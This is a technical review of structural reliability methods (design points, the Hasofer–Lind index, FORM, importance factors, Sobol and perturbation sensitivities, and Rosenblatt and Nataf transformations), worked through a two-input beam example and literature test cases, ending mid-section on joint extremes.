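# Design-point importance sampling: from structural reliability to learned systems

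## Limit states, failure probability and the design point

Structural reliability is the study of the probability that a structure will fail when its strength or loads are uncertain. These probabilities are small, and calculating them directly usually takes too much computation. Engineers therefore first look for the design point, which is the most probable combination of inputs at which the structure fails. They can then approximate the boundary of the failure region near that point with a flat or curved surface, which makes the probability easy to calculate. Alternatively, they can draw random samples around the design point and weight each one to correct for sampling more heavily there, a technique called importance sampling.

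This procedure can be used outside structural engineering. Der Kiureghian claims in *Structural and System Reliability* that the methods can solve any problem for which someone can write a function separating a system's acceptable states from its unacceptable ones. Researchers have applied them on that basis to learned systems: classifiers, controllers and vehicles whose behaviour depends on a model fitted to data.

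### Random inputs and the limit state function

The calculation starts with quantities that the engineer cannot fix in advance, such as material strengths, dimensions, weights, wind and snow. The engineer collects them in a vector x = (x₁, …, xₙ) and assigns them a joint probability density f(x), which describes how likely each combination of values is.

"Random" here covers missing knowledge as well as natural variation, and Der Kiureghian applies the same rules of probability to both. The bedrock under a future building lies at one definite depth, but an engineer without a borehole has to estimate that depth from neighbouring sites. Der Kiureghian treats the resulting probability as the engineer's degree of belief. A failure probability computed this way therefore depends on what the designer knows as well as on the structure.

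Ditlevsen and Madsen (2005), in *Structural Reliability Methods*, define a limit state as a state in which the structure is just on the point of not satisfying some requirement. The limit state function g(x) is positive when the system is safe and zero or negative when it fails, and the inputs at which g(x) = 0 form the failure boundary. Their simplest case is a rope of strength r carrying a weight s, for which g = r − s. If the hook holding the rope can also break, and has strength h, the function becomes g = min(r, h) − s, and the boundary has a corner where the two ways of failing meet.

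A requirement that the rope should not stretch too far needs its own function. A rope of length l, cross-section a and elasticity E stretches by ls/(aE) under the burden s, so if the permitted stretch is δ, one can use g = δaE − ls. The rope may violate this requirement without breaking, so "failure" in this field need not mean collapse. The National Bureau of Standards, now NIST, stated this explicitly in its 1980 report on load requirements for American buildings. The report separates ultimate limit states, such as overturning, buckling and fracture, from serviceability limit states, such as cracking, sagging and uncomfortable vibration. It accepts a higher probability for the latter because fewer lives depend on them.

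The choice of g is not unique. For example, g³ has the same sign as g everywhere and the same boundary, so a sound measure of safety must have the same value for both. This property is called invariance.

### A beam with two random inputs

A beam with only two inputs is enough to show most of the ideas. Its resistance R has a normal distribution with mean 160 and standard deviation 12. The load effect S, meaning the internal force that the loads produce in the beam, in the same units, has a normal distribution with mean 100 and standard deviation 16. The two are independent, and the beam fails when the load effect reaches the resistance, so

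g = R − S.

The difference of two independent normal variables is again normal. Here it has mean 160 − 100 = 60 and standard deviation √(12² + 16²) = 20. Failure thus requires g to fall 60/20 = 3 standard deviations below its mean, and the probability of that is

p = Φ(−3) = 0.00135,

where Φ is the distribution function of a normal variable with mean 0 and variance 1. About one such beam in 740 fails.

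An engineer of the 1950s would have described the same beam by its factor of safety, the ratio of strength to load, which is 160/100 = 1.6 at the mean values. This ratio does not account for scatter. If both standard deviations were twice as large, it would still be 1.6, but the standard deviation of g would be 40 and the failure probability would be Φ(−1.5) = 0.067, about fifty times higher. In NIST's *Probability-Based Load Criteria for Structural Design*, Bruce Ellingwood, who led the 1980 work, recalls that under the older codes nobody knew the risk of failure for a given factor. A factor of 5/3 was a value judgement that the code writers based on experience.

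### The failure probability as an integral, and the cost of counting

For any number of inputs the failure probability is the integral of their density over the failure set:

p = ∫ f(x) dx, taken over all x with g(x) ≤ 0.

The beam is unusual in that this integral has a closed form. According to the NIST report, engineers seldom have enough data to know f precisely, and even when they do, the numerical integration is usually impractical. For example, a grid with twenty values for each of ten inputs requires about ten trillion evaluations of g, and each evaluation may be a full computer simulation of the structure.

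Plain Monte Carlo sampling avoids the grid. The engineer draws N independent sets of inputs from f, evaluates g for each, and takes the fraction that fail as the estimate of p. Each run is a trial that fails with probability p, so the number of failures has a binomial distribution and the estimated fraction has variance p(1 − p)/N. Dividing by p² gives the squared coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the estimate relative to its mean, squared:

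δ² = (1 − p)/(Np).

For the beam, with p = 0.00135 and a target of δ = 0.10, N is about 74,000. About 100 of those runs end in failure, and the accuracy comes almost entirely from them. The other 73,900 simulate ordinary beams under ordinary loads, which do not fail.

A computer can do this almost instantly for the two-variable beam. If each run were a one-minute structural simulation, 74,000 runs would take 51 days on a single processor. The required number of runs grows as 1/p, so a failure probability of one in a million would need 100 million runs for the same relative error, which would take about 190 years. Halving the relative error quadruples the number of runs.

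Plain sampling still has advantages. The formula for δ does not contain the number of inputs, and the method needs only the sign of g, so it works even with a model that returns only "safe" or "failed". Vořechovský (2022), in *Reliability analysis of discrete-state performance functions via adaptive sequential sampling*, calls it very robust and quite inefficient, both because it makes no special use of what is known about g, the density or the geometry of the inputs. Faster methods gain their speed by using such knowledge, and they can give wrong results where it is mistaken.

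### Standard normal space and the design point

The knowledge that matters most is geometric, and it becomes visible after a change of units. Instead of R and S, take

u₁ = (R − 160)/12 and u₂ = (S − 100)/16,

which measure how many standard deviations each input lies from its mean. Both are independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1, and the space they span is called standard normal space. Inputs with other distributions, or inputs that depend on one another, need a more elaborate transformation to get there. The origin stands for a beam with average resistance under an average load.

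In n dimensions the density in this space is

φ(u) = (2π)^(−n/2) exp(−‖u‖²/2),

where ‖u‖ is the distance from the origin. Direction does not enter. All points at the same distance are equally probable, and the logarithm of the density falls with the square of that distance. The failure point with the highest density is therefore also the failure point closest to the origin, as *Decision-theoretic reliability sensitivity* (2021) derives from the rotational symmetry of the density. This is the design point, u*, and its distance from the origin is the reliability index, β.

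To find it for the beam, substitute R = 160 + 12u₁ and S = 100 + 16u₂ into g. The limit state function becomes

G(u) = 60 + 12u₁ − 16u₂,

and the failure boundary G = 0 is a straight line. The shortest path from the origin to a line meets it at a right angle, so it runs along the gradient of G, which is (12, −16) and has length √(12² + 16²) = 20. G decreases in the opposite direction. Dividing by the length and reversing the sign gives the importance direction, the unit vector that points from the origin towards failure:

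α = (−0.6, 0.8).

The distance to the line is β = 60/20 = 3, and so

u* = βα = (−1.8, 2.4).

In the original units, the design point is R = 160 − 1.8 × 12 = 138.4 and S = 100 + 2.4 × 16 = 138.4. The two values are equal because the point lies on the failure boundary. The beam's most probable failure combines a resistance 1.8 standard deviations below average with a load 2.4 standard deviations above average.

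The distance also gives the failure probability. Since G(u) = 20(3 − α·u), the beam fails exactly when α·u, the component of u along the importance direction, is at least 3. This component is a normal variable with mean 0 and variance 1 whichever way α points, so the failure probability is again Φ(−3) = 0.00135. The calculation needs no approximation because the boundary is straight.

### Why the nearest failure point matters

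The beam can fail at any point where R = S, and the probability density is far lower at some of those points than at others.

| R = S at failure | u₁ | u₂ | Distance from origin | Density relative to the design point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −5.00 | 0.00 | 5.00 | 0.0003 |
| 120 | −3.33 | 1.25 | 3.56 | 0.16 |
| 138.4 | −1.80 | 2.40 | 3.00 | 1 |
| 150 | −0.83 | 3.13 | 3.23 | 0.48 |
| 160 | 0.00 | 3.75 | 3.75 | 0.08 |

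The first row describes a beam that fails under an average load only because its resistance is low. The density there is about one three-thousandth of the density at the design point. Ditlevsen and Madsen prove that the density along any flat boundary follows a normal curve with standard deviation 1, centred on the point nearest the origin, which explains these figures. For the beam, moving one standard deviation along the boundary changes both R and S by 9.6.

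Beyond the boundary the density drops even faster. The probability that α·u exceeds 3.5 is 0.00023, so about 83 per cent of all failures lie within half a unit of the boundary. For the beam, this means that the load effect exceeds the resistance by less than 10 in about five failures out of six. Nearly all of the integral comes from a small region around (−1.8, 2.4), so a method can concentrate its computation there once the region has been located.

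Two qualifications apply even at this early stage. "Most probable" refers to standard normal space, and Vořechovský warns that when the transformation into that space is nonlinear, the design point may not be the most likely failure point in the original units. (For the beam it is, because the transformation only shifts and stretches the axes.)

The other, more serious qualification is that distance alone does not determine the probability when the boundary is not flat. As an extreme example, suppose a system failed whenever u lay more than 3 from the origin in any direction. Its nearest failure points would be as far away as the beam's, but its failure probability would be 0.011 with two inputs and 0.53 with ten. Der Kiureghian (2024) explains in *Time-Variant Reliability Analysis by FORM and SORM* that the volume at larger distances grows rapidly with the number of inputs, so the neighbourhood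 of the design point may stop dominating the integral. He adds that in many structural problems with a large number of inputs, the boundary stays close to flat in most directions. Whether the same holds for a neural network is an empirical question.

### From building codes to learned systems

Max Mayer proposed deriving safety factors from means and standard deviations in 1926, but the idea had little effect on practice until Cornell (1969), in *A Probability-Based Structural Code*, proposed a second-moment code, which uses only those two kinds of quantity. In 1974 Hasofer and Lind took the distance to the failure boundary as the measure of safety. Over the following decade researchers developed the first- and second-order reliability methods, FORM and SORM, which replace the boundary near the design point with a plane or a curved surface. The American national standard adopted the load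 requirements of the 1980 report in its 1982 edition, and importance sampling reached the field in 1983, by Vořechovský's account. Breitung, in *Is it time to adjust the sails?*, recalls that the early problems had few variables and smooth limit states. Models have since changed in size and structure, and when FORM and SORM became inefficient for problems with many inputs, research after 2000 turned to refined forms of Monte Carlo. Breitung, in *Failure Probability Estimation, a Short History*, considers part of that work a detour, because on his asymptotic analysis the newer schemes still sample near the design points. Recent work applies the same geometry to neural networks, neural controllers and automated vehicles.

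The evidence starts with mathematical results, followed by numerical tests with known answers, the calibration of design codes, and records of structures that failed. Studies of learned systems come last because their weight as evidence depends on how many of the conditions behind the earlier results still hold for those systems.

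## The Hasofer–Lind reliability index and what its components mean

The beam's reliability index of 3 is both the distance from the origin to the failure boundary and the ratio of the mean of g to its standard deviation. Cornell's 1969 code proposal used the ratio. In 1974, Hasofer and Lind replaced the ratio with the distance because the ratio depends on how the engineer writes g.

### Cornell's index and its flaw

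When g is linear, the mean and standard deviation in Cornell's ratio can be computed from the means, standard deviations and correlations of the inputs, so the engineer does not have to choose a distribution. This was an advantage because data were scarce in the field.

When g is not linear, its mean and standard deviation do depend on the distributions. Engineers avoided this difficulty by replacing g with its tangent at the mean point μ, which for independent inputs gives

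β_μ = g(μ) / √(Σ g_i² σ_i²),

where g_i is the partial derivative of g with respect to input i at the mean point and σ_i is that input's standard deviation.

The beam fails when R ≤ S, and an engineer can write this condition in many ways. As long as strength and load are positive, all five functions below have the same sign for any given beam.

| Limit state function | Value at the means | Standard deviation of the tangent | Index | Φ(−index) |
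|---|---|---|---|---|
| R − S | 60 | 20 | 3.00 | 0.00135 |
| ln(R/S) | 0.470 | 0.177 | 2.66 | 0.0039 |
| R/S − 1 | 0.600 | 0.283 | 2.12 | 0.017 |
| 1 − S/R | 0.375 | 0.110 | 3.40 | 0.00034 |
| (R − S)³ | 216,000 | 216,000 | 1.00 | 0.16 |

Converting the indices into probabilities gives the same beam a failure probability of one in about 2,900 or one in six, depending on the algebraic form used. The estimate can be too high or too low.

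This happens because the tangent at the mean point reaches zero in the wrong place. A beam of average resistance, 160, fails at a load of 160, but the tangent to R/S − 1 is already zero at a load of 137.5. The problem remains even when the inputs scatter little, although a tangent is accurate close to the point where it touches. Ditlevsen and Madsen show that cubing g divides the index by three however small the standard deviations are.

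The early users could accept this. Cornell worked with R − S, while Esteva and Rosenblueth used the logarithmic form in the table's second row. Both applied their index within a narrow range of structures, for example to calibrate the code rule for a single strength formula, which only requires an index to be consistent with itself. Comparing different kinds of structure required a better index.

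### Distance in place of the ratio

Ditlevsen set out the difficulty in a 1973 report, *Structural Reliability and the Invariance Problem*, and Lind had noticed it too. The solution that Hasofer and Lind published in 1974 starts from the fact that, for a linear g, Cornell's ratio equals the distance from the origin to the failure boundary once the inputs have mean 0, standard deviation 1 and no correlation. They made the distance the definition:

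β = min ‖u‖ over all u with G(u) = 0,

where G is the limit state function expressed in the rescaled variables u. Only the location of the boundary enters. All five functions in the table have the same boundary, the line R = S, so all five now give β = 3. The definition still needs nothing beyond means, standard deviations and correlations. (Freudenthal had shown the geometric property in an example in 1956, but he worked with complete probability models, which were hard to compute at the time.)

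Ditlevsen and Madsen prove that the new index equals Cornell's ratio with the tangent taken at the design point instead of the mean point. For R/S − 1, the derivatives at R = S = 138.4 are 1/138.4 and −1/138.4, so the tangent there is (R − S)/138.4. Its mean is 60/138.4, its standard deviation is 20/138.4, and the ratio is 3. When the boundary is curved, the engineer has to search for the design point, usually by computing a tangent, moving to the nearest point on the tangent and repeating.

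Their proof requires a nonzero gradient on the boundary. The gradient of (R − S)³ is zero there, so a gradient-based search has no direction to follow, although the distance is still 3. Vořechovský makes the more general point that rewriting g can change the result of any method that uses its numerical values, even if the failure set stays the same. An algorithm for computing the Hasofer–Lind index may therefore depend on how g is written, even though the index itself does not.

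### The FORM probability

A distance alone is not a probability. To get one, FORM assumes full distributions for the inputs, transforms them to independent standard normal variables, and replaces G by its tangent at the design point:

G₁(u) = ‖∇G(u*)‖ (β − α·u).

This has the same form as the beam's limit state function. The component α·U of the random vector U along α is again a standard normal variable, so

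p ≈ P(α·U ≥ β) = Φ(−β).

The result is exact if the boundary is flat in standard normal space, as it is for normal inputs with a linear g. The boundary would also be flat if R and S were lognormal, for example, because their logarithms would be normal and the boundary ln R = ln S is linear in those logarithms.

When the boundary is curved, Φ(−β) is too high if the whole failure set lies beyond the tangent plane, and too low if the failure set contains everything beyond the plane and some points in front of it. The distance β is the same in both cases, which is why Ditlevsen and Madsen call the index crude. They defend it by arguing that realistic structures often have an almost flat boundary in the region that contributes most of the failure probability.

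Two sets of numerical tests give an idea of the size of the error. In *Variance-based reliability sensitivity analysis and the FORM α-factors*, Papaioannou and Straub (2021) analysed a steel column and a truss, choosing cases where they expected FORM to do reasonably well. In *Density modification based reliability sensitivity analysis*, Lemaître, Sergienko and colleagues (2018) used a flat boundary, a model of a river flooding a dyke, and the Ishigami function, an oscillating function used as a hard test for sensitivity methods.

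| Problem | Number of random inputs | FORM probability | Reference probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat boundary | 4 | 0.0140 | 0.0140 (exact) |
| Steel column | 5 | 0.0000819 | 0.0000835 |
| Truss deflection | 10 | 0.028 | 0.043 |
| River flood | 4 | 0.00058 | 0.00086 |
| Ishigami function | 3 | 0.54 | 0.0061 |

The truss and flood errors, about a third of the true value, may be tolerable where the inputs are uncertain. The Ishigami result is useless, and it is easy to recognise as wrong because Φ(−β) exceeds one half only if β is negative, which means the system fails at the origin. The Ishigami test function equals 7 at the origin, so the system is safe at that point.

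### Importance factors and sensitivities

The vector α also shows how much each input matters. Since the Uᵢ are independent with variance 1, the variance of the tangent function is

Var(G₁) = ‖∇G(u*)‖² (α₁² + … + αₙ²) = ‖∇G(u*)‖²,

and variable i contributes the share αᵢ². These shares are the importance factors, and they add up to 1. The beam has α = (−0.6, 0.8), so the factor is 0.36 for the resistance and 0.64 for the load. The original variances give the same result: 12² = 144 and 16² = 256 out of a total of 400. Squaring removes the signs, which are worth keeping, because they show that failure comes from low resistance and high load.

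An importance factor is a share of the variance of the linearised g, not a share of the failure probability. We cannot attribute 36 per cent of the failures to weak beams and 64 per cent to heavy loads, because nearly every failure involves both.

The factors become more useful when one asks how β responds to a change in an input's distribution. Write β = α·u*. If a mean or standard deviation changes slightly, the design point moves and α turns. But α keeps its length, so its change is perpendicular to α itself, hence also to u*, and adds nothing to β at first order. One can therefore hold the design point fixed in its original units and differentiate only the rescaling uᵢ = (xᵢ − μᵢ)/σᵢ. For independent normal inputs, Ditlevsen and Madsen obtain

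∂β/∂μᵢ = −αᵢ/σᵢ and ∂β/∂σᵢ = −βαᵢ²/σᵢ.

For the beam, increasing the mean resistance by one unit raises β by 0.05, and increasing the mean load by one unit lowers it by 0.05. Increasing the standard deviation by one unit lowers β by 0.09 for the resistance and by 0.12 for the load.

The formula for σᵢ shows that the importance factor αᵢ² is about the percentage by which β rises when the standard deviation of input i falls by one per cent. Reducing the load's standard deviation by a tenth raises β from 3 to 3.20 and roughly halves the failure probability, to 0.00069. Reducing the resistance's standard deviation by a tenth instead raises β to 3.11 and lowers the failure probability to 0.00094.

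These derivatives should be used to extrapolate β rather than p, because p is usually a strongly curved function of the input parameters. If the mean load rises by 20, extrapolating β gives 3 − 20 × 0.05 = 2, which is exact in this example, and the probability becomes Φ(−2) = 0.023. Extrapolating p linearly instead gives 0.0058, about a quarter of the true value.

### Fixing a variable

Engineers often want to simplify a model by treating a minor input as a constant. If input i takes the value uᵢ in standard normal space, the remaining inputs have to supply β − αᵢuᵢ, and their combined standard deviation is √(1 − αᵢ²). The reliability index becomes

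(β − αᵢuᵢ)/√(1 − αᵢ²).

Fixing a variable at its median, uᵢ = 0, multiplies β by 1/√(1 − αᵢ²). Madsen introduced this multiplier, called the omission sensitivity factor, in a 1988 paper in *Structural Safety*. It is never less than 1, so fixing a variable at its median never makes the structure look less safe.

Fixing the beam's resistance at its mean of 160 raises β from 3 to 60/16 = 3.75 and lowers the calculated failure probability to about a fifteenth of its true value. The resistance's importance factor of 0.36 is clearly too high for its uncertainty to be ignored. If the factor were 0.01, β would rise by only half a per cent, from 3 to 3.015, but the calculated probability would still fall by about 5 per cent. The same relative change in β has a larger effect on the probability of rarer failures, so a single cut-off for all problems is not advisable. An engineer who has to fix the beam's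 resistance can choose a less favourable value instead. At 148, one standard deviation below the mean, the index is (148 − 100)/16 = 3, as in the full model.

### Where the importance factors mislead

Everything above assumes independent inputs, one design point and a nearly flat boundary. If the inputs are correlated, αᵢ² belongs to a transformed variable uᵢ that may mix several physical quantities, and the engineer has some freedom in how to do the mixing. Let the beam's resistance and load have a correlation of 0.5. Then β is 4.16 under any valid transformation. But if u₁ represents the resistance and u₂ the part of the load that the resistance does not explain, the factors are 0.08 and 0.92. If u₁ represents the load and u₂ the unexplained part of the resistance, they are 0.48 for the load and 0.52 for the resistance, which reverses the ranking. (Some design codes, among them the Eurocode,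 avoid computing α case by case and prescribe fixed values.)

A system with two design points has two vectors α. Suppose it fails when either u₁ or u₂ reaches 3. The inputs are equally important by symmetry, and the failure probability is about 0.0027. A search that stops at the point (3, 0) gives half that probability, an importance factor of 1 for u₁, and a factor of 0 for u₂. According to Vořechovský, FORM still has no satisfactory solution for multiple design points.

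Curvature can also give a variable an importance factor of 0 even though it affects the failure probability. Suppose a system fails when u₁ + 0.1u₂² ≥ 3. The nearest failure point is again (3, 0), and u₂ again has an importance factor of 0. But the failure probability is 0.0021 when u₂ varies and 0.00135 with u₂ fixed at zero. The importance factor misses this difference because the tangent plane captures only the boundary's slope at one point, and u₂ acts through the curvature.

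### Comparison with other sensitivity measures

Sobol indices, the standard variance-based measures, do not require a design point. In their usual form they divide the variance of a model's output, here g, among the inputs. Most (2024), in *Efficient variance-based reliability sensitivity analysis*, considers this a suitable guide to the failure probability only if g is almost linear and the inputs are almost normal. One can instead apply the indices to the failure indicator, which equals 1 when the system fails and 0 otherwise. The first-order index for input i is then the share of the indicator's variance that would disappear, on average, if one learned the value of that input. The total-effect index is the share that would remain, on average, if one learned every input except i.

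For a flat boundary, Papaioannou and Straub prove that both depend only on β and αᵢ². The first-order index is

Sᵢ = [1/(p(1 − p))] ∫ φ₂(−β, −β; r) dr, taken from r = 0 to r = αᵢ²,

where φ₂ is the density of two standard normal variables with correlation r. The total-effect index is the same integral taken from 1 − αᵢ² to 1. Both grow with αᵢ², so all three measures rank the inputs identically, but the numbers themselves differ widely, as the beam shows.

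| Measure | Resistance | Load |
|---|---|---|
| Importance factor | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Omission factor | 1.25 | 1.67 |
| First-order index of failure | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| Total-effect index of failure | 0.87 | 0.97 |

Knowing only the load or only the resistance is little help in predicting whether this beam will fail. About 85 per cent of the variance comes from the two in combination, a share that grows as failure becomes rarer. In the steel column, the permanent load has an importance factor of 0.015 but a total-effect index of 0.24. Papaioannou and Straub therefore recommend setting the threshold for fixing variables on the total-effect index, then converting it to a threshold on αᵢ² for the given β. Their formulas reproduced the Monte Carlo ranking even for the truss, where FORM underestimated the failure probability by a third. Papaioannou and Straub advise against the approach for strongly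 nonlinear problems.

When inputs are correlated, one can still compute Sobol indices, but they no longer identify where the variability comes from, as Demange-Chryst, Bachoc and Morio (2022) explain in *Shapley effect estimation in reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs*. The paper instead uses Shapley effects, which average an input's contribution over all groups of other inputs to which it could be added. Shapley effects are never negative and add up to 1, whether or not the inputs are correlated.

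Lemaître and colleagues instead measure how much p would change if the assumed distribution of an input were wrong. They shift the input's mean or variance, choosing the new density closest to the old one by an information-theoretic measure. They then reweight the existing Monte Carlo sample to get the new probability, p_new, without running the model again. Their index is the relative increase, p_new/p − 1, when the probability rises, and 1 − p/p_new when it falls. Raising the beam's mean load by one standard deviation gives p_new = 0.0139 and an index of 9.3.

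Lemaître and colleagues' flat-boundary test has four standard normal inputs with coefficients 1, −6, 4 and 0. FORM needed 39 model runs and gave nearly exact importance factors of 0.018, 0.679, 0.302 and 0. Estimating the Sobol indices took 600,000 runs per repetition and gave the same ranking. The perturbation indices, estimated from 100,000 runs, also identified the two strong inputs, but distinguished the weak input from the irrelevant one only when the mean was shifted by more than 0.6 standard deviations. Lemaître and colleagues argue that their indices are still much more informative because they show which changes make failure more likely. This advantage is smaller on a flat boundary, where the signs of α already give the direction.

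The perturbation indices are most valuable in the Ishigami test. The failure set has six separate regions, and FORM assigned all the importance to the second input, based on a design point that the paper calls aberrant. The total-effect indices were 0.82, 0.68 and 0.93, which shows strong interaction but barely distinguishes the inputs. The perturbations distinguished them by their effects on failure: raising the first input's mean almost eliminated it, large shifts of the third input's mean in either direction made it about ten times more likely, and reducing the third input's variance made it much rarer.

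The methods disagree less in the flood model. The importance factors are 0.73 for the friction coefficient of the river bed and 0.25 for the flow rate, but shifting either mean by the same number of standard deviations has a similar effect, slightly larger for friction. Part of the disagreement arises because shifting a mean by one standard deviation changes β by αᵢ, while the importance factor is αᵢ². The square roots of the two factors are 0.85 and 0.50, which are closer together than the factors themselves.

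Perturbations are hard to compare when the inputs have different distributions, as Lemaître and colleagues admit. Shifting the mean of a normal variable translates its density, but shifting the mean of a uniform variable far enough concentrates its density near one end of the range. Shifting each mean by the same percentage is no better. For two normal inputs with variance 1 and means of 1 and 10,000, a 10 per cent shift is a tenth of a standard deviation for the first and a thousand standard deviations for the second.

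## Mapping real distributions into standard normal space

The beam's two inputs were normal and independent, so subtracting each mean and dividing by each standard deviation mapped them into standard normal space. Few real inputs meet both conditions. Annual maximum loads are skewed towards high values, strengths cannot fall below zero, and storms bring high winds and high waves together.

Counting standard deviations does not give a reliable probability for non-normal inputs. For example, an input spread evenly between two limits is never more than about 1.73 standard deviations from its mean. If a system fails only when this input is at least 2 standard deviations above its mean, its failure probability is zero, but Φ(−2) gives 0.023.

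A point's distance from the origin indicates how rare it is only if the probability density depends on that distance alone, meaning the density is rotationally symmetric. *Isoprobabilistic transformations*, from the manual of the reliability software library OpenTURNS, gives this symmetry as the reason for transforming the inputs.

### A skewed load

For a single input with a continuous distribution function F, the transformation is

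u = Φ⁻¹(F(x)).

It takes each value x to the standard normal value that has the same probability of not being exceeded. Suppose the beam's load keeps its mean of 100 and standard deviation of 16 but follows a Gumbel distribution, a common model for yearly maxima:

F(s) = exp(−exp(−0.0802(s − 92.8))).

The probability that the load stays below 140 is F(140) = 0.9775. A standard normal variable stays below 2.00 with the same probability, so a load of 140 maps to u = 2.00. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation would have given 2.50.

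| Load | Standard deviations from the mean | u for the Gumbel load |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | −2.50 | −4.76 |
| 80 | −1.25 | −1.54 |
| 100 | 0.00 | 0.18 |
| 120 | 1.25 | 1.24 |
| 140 | 2.50 | 2.00 |
| 160 | 3.75 | 2.61 |
| 180 | 5.00 | 3.11 |

High loads move closer to the origin because they are more likely than under a normal distribution, and low loads move away. If the resistance is still normal, the design point shifts from R = S = 138.4 to R = S = 150, where u* = (−0.83, 2.32). The reliability index falls from 3 to 2.47, and the FORM probability rises from 0.00135 to 0.0068. The exact probability is 0.0072. FORM now has a small error because the transformation bends the straight line R = S into a curve.

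This beam also illustrates Vořechovský's warning about the phrase "most probable failure point". In the original units, the density along the boundary is highest at R = S = 148.6, not at 150.

The transformation works for any continuous distribution. A discrete input, such as the number of vehicles, has a distribution function that jumps, which puts steps in the failure boundary.

### Dependent inputs and the Rosenblatt transformation

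Transforming each input separately makes each one normal but leaves them dependent. Rosenblatt published a remedy in 1952, which is to condition each input on the ones before it:

u₁ = Φ⁻¹(F₁(x₁))

u₂ = Φ⁻¹(F₂(x₂ | x₁))

…

uₙ = Φ⁻¹(Fₙ(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)).

Here F₂(x₂ | x₁) is the distribution function of the second input when the first has the value x₁. Whatever that value is, the conditional probability level of the second input is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so knowing u₁ gives no information about u₂. The same argument applies at each later step, so the transformed variables are independent standard normals.

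Hohenbichler and Rackwitz (1981), in *Non-Normal Dependent Vectors in Structural Safety*, used a transformation of this kind to reduce structural problems with non-normal, dependent inputs to the standard case. Their method requires either the joint distribution function or a suitable set of conditional distributions, which are hard to obtain from most data.

### The order of conditioning

The engineer must choose an order for the inputs. All n! orderings of n inputs are mathematically valid, but they can give different reliability indices.

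Lebrun and Dutfoy (2009), in *Do Rosenblatt and Nataf isoprobabilistic transformations really differ?*, show this with two exponential inputs, X₁ with mean 1 and X₂ with mean 1/3. The system fails when 8X₁ + 2X₂ ≤ 1. They make the inputs dependent with a Frank copula, which belongs to a standard one-parameter family. A copula is a joint distribution for the probability levels F₁(x₁) and F₂(x₂). It describes how the inputs vary together, separately from how each varies on its own.

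| | X₁ first | X₂ first |
|---|---|---|
| Design point (x₁, x₂) | (0.113, 0.046) | (0.111, 0.058) |
| Reliability index | 1.24 | 1.17 |
| FORM probability | 0.107 | 0.122 |
| Exact probability | 0.104 | 0.104 |

The exact failure probability is the same under both orders, but the failure boundary has a different shape in standard normal space under each, so FORM replaces it with a different tangent hyperplane. The Hasofer–Lind index can therefore depend on how the engineer transforms the inputs, even though it doesn't depend on how g is written.

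Differences of this size also appear in larger problems. In *Application of the Rosenblatt transformation in First-Order System Reliability approximations*, Meinen and Steenbergen (2025) analysed systems of up to ten identical components with nonlinear limit state functions. Each system failed if any component failed, and a Frank copula described the dependence between two load variables in each component. In most cases, reversing the order changed the estimated system failure probability by between 10 and 30 per cent.

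They recommend agreeing on an order for the inputs in advance and recording it, and trying several orders where accuracy matters. Trying every order soon becomes impossible, because ten dependent inputs can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways.

### The Nataf transformation

Engineers often know only the distribution of each input on its own (the marginal distributions) and the correlations between pairs of inputs. The Nataf transformation, named after the author of a 1962 note, builds a joint distribution from this information. According to Lebrun and Dutfoy, *Structural Reliability under Incomplete Probability Information* (Der Kiureghian and Liu, 1986) helped popularise it in the field.

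The first step transforms each input separately, wᵢ = Φ⁻¹(Fᵢ(xᵢ)). The second step assumes that the variables wᵢ are jointly normal and looks for their correlations. These generally differ from the correlations of the original inputs because the first step stretches the scales unevenly. If inputs i and j have correlation rᵢⱼ, the adjusted correlation ρᵢⱼ must satisfy

rᵢⱼ = ∬ zᵢ zⱼ φ₂(wᵢ, wⱼ; ρᵢⱼ) dwᵢ dwⱼ,

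where zᵢ = (xᵢ − μᵢ)/σᵢ is the rescaled original input, written as a function of wᵢ.

The correlation between two normal inputs needs no adjustment. For two lognormal inputs whose standard deviations equal their means, a correlation of 0.5 becomes ln 1.5/ln 2 = 0.585. Most other combinations have no such formula, and software such as the Python library UQpy solves for the adjusted correlation by iteration.

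Sometimes no solution exists. The two lognormal inputs above cannot have a correlation below −0.5 under any joint distribution, so a reported value of −0.6 means the correlation or the marginal distributions are wrong. With three or more inputs, the adjusted correlations may also fail to form a valid correlation matrix, even if each pair has a solution.

The last step removes the correlation. The engineer factorises the adjusted correlation matrix as LLᵀ, where L is lower triangular (the Cholesky factor), and sets u = L⁻¹w. With two inputs,

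u₁ = w₁ and u₂ = (w₂ − ρw₁)/√(1 − ρ²).

With ρ = 0.5, the point w = (1, 1) maps to u = (1, 0.577), as in the worked example in FFPACK's *Nataf algorithm*. Its distance from the origin drops from 1.41 to 1.15 because a high second value is more likely when the first is high.

### The Gaussian copula

The second step assumes that the variables wᵢ are jointly normal, which means that the original inputs have a Gaussian copula, also called a normal copula. Lebrun and Dutfoy made this explicit in an earlier paper, *An innovating analysis of the Nataf transformation from the copula viewpoint* (2009), which also warns against describing dependence by a linear correlation matrix. Such a matrix does not determine the joint distribution, and the Nataf transformation specifies the rest by using a Gaussian copula. According to Ansys' *Multivariate Distributions*, for example, optiSLang uses the Nataf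 model to combine correlated inputs of arbitrary distribution types, so users who enter such inputs are choosing a Gaussian copula.

Lebrun and Dutfoy prove that the Nataf and Rosenblatt transformations are identical when the copula is Gaussian. In a jointly normal vector, the conditional mean of each component is a linear function of the earlier ones, and its conditional variance is constant. Successive conditioning therefore multiplies w by a lower triangular matrix with positive diagonal entries. L⁻¹ is the only such matrix that makes the components independent with variance 1.

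With a Gaussian copula, changing the order of conditioning only rotates or reflects standard normal space about the origin, so the reliability index, the curvatures of the boundary and the FORM and SORM probabilities stay the same. For the exponential example with ρ = 0.5, either order gives a reliability index of 1.30 and a FORM probability of 0.098. The exact probability is 0.087.

The importance factors still change, as they did for the beam with correlated inputs. The direction vectors that Meinen and Steenbergen report for the exponential example give X₁ a factor of 0.98 if it comes first and 0.63 if it comes second.

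This can cause errors when different experts analyse different components. Meinen and Steenbergen took two fully dependent copies of the exponential example, which always fail together, so the system should have the same failure probability as one copy. It did when both analyses used the same order, but the estimate rose from 0.098 to 0.133 when the orders differed. The procedure for combining components calculates their correlation from their importance directions, which now referred to different transformed variables. It therefore gave a correlation of 0.87 instead of 1 and treated the copies as partly independent.

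### Joint extremes

The choice of copula matters most when failure requires several inputs to be extreme at once. For example, two loads have the same rank correlation (Kendall's tau of one third) under a Gaussian copula with ρ = 0.5 as under a suitably chosen Gumbel copula, but the Gumbel copula ties high values together more strongly. The table gives the probability that the second load exceeds its threshold given that the first has.

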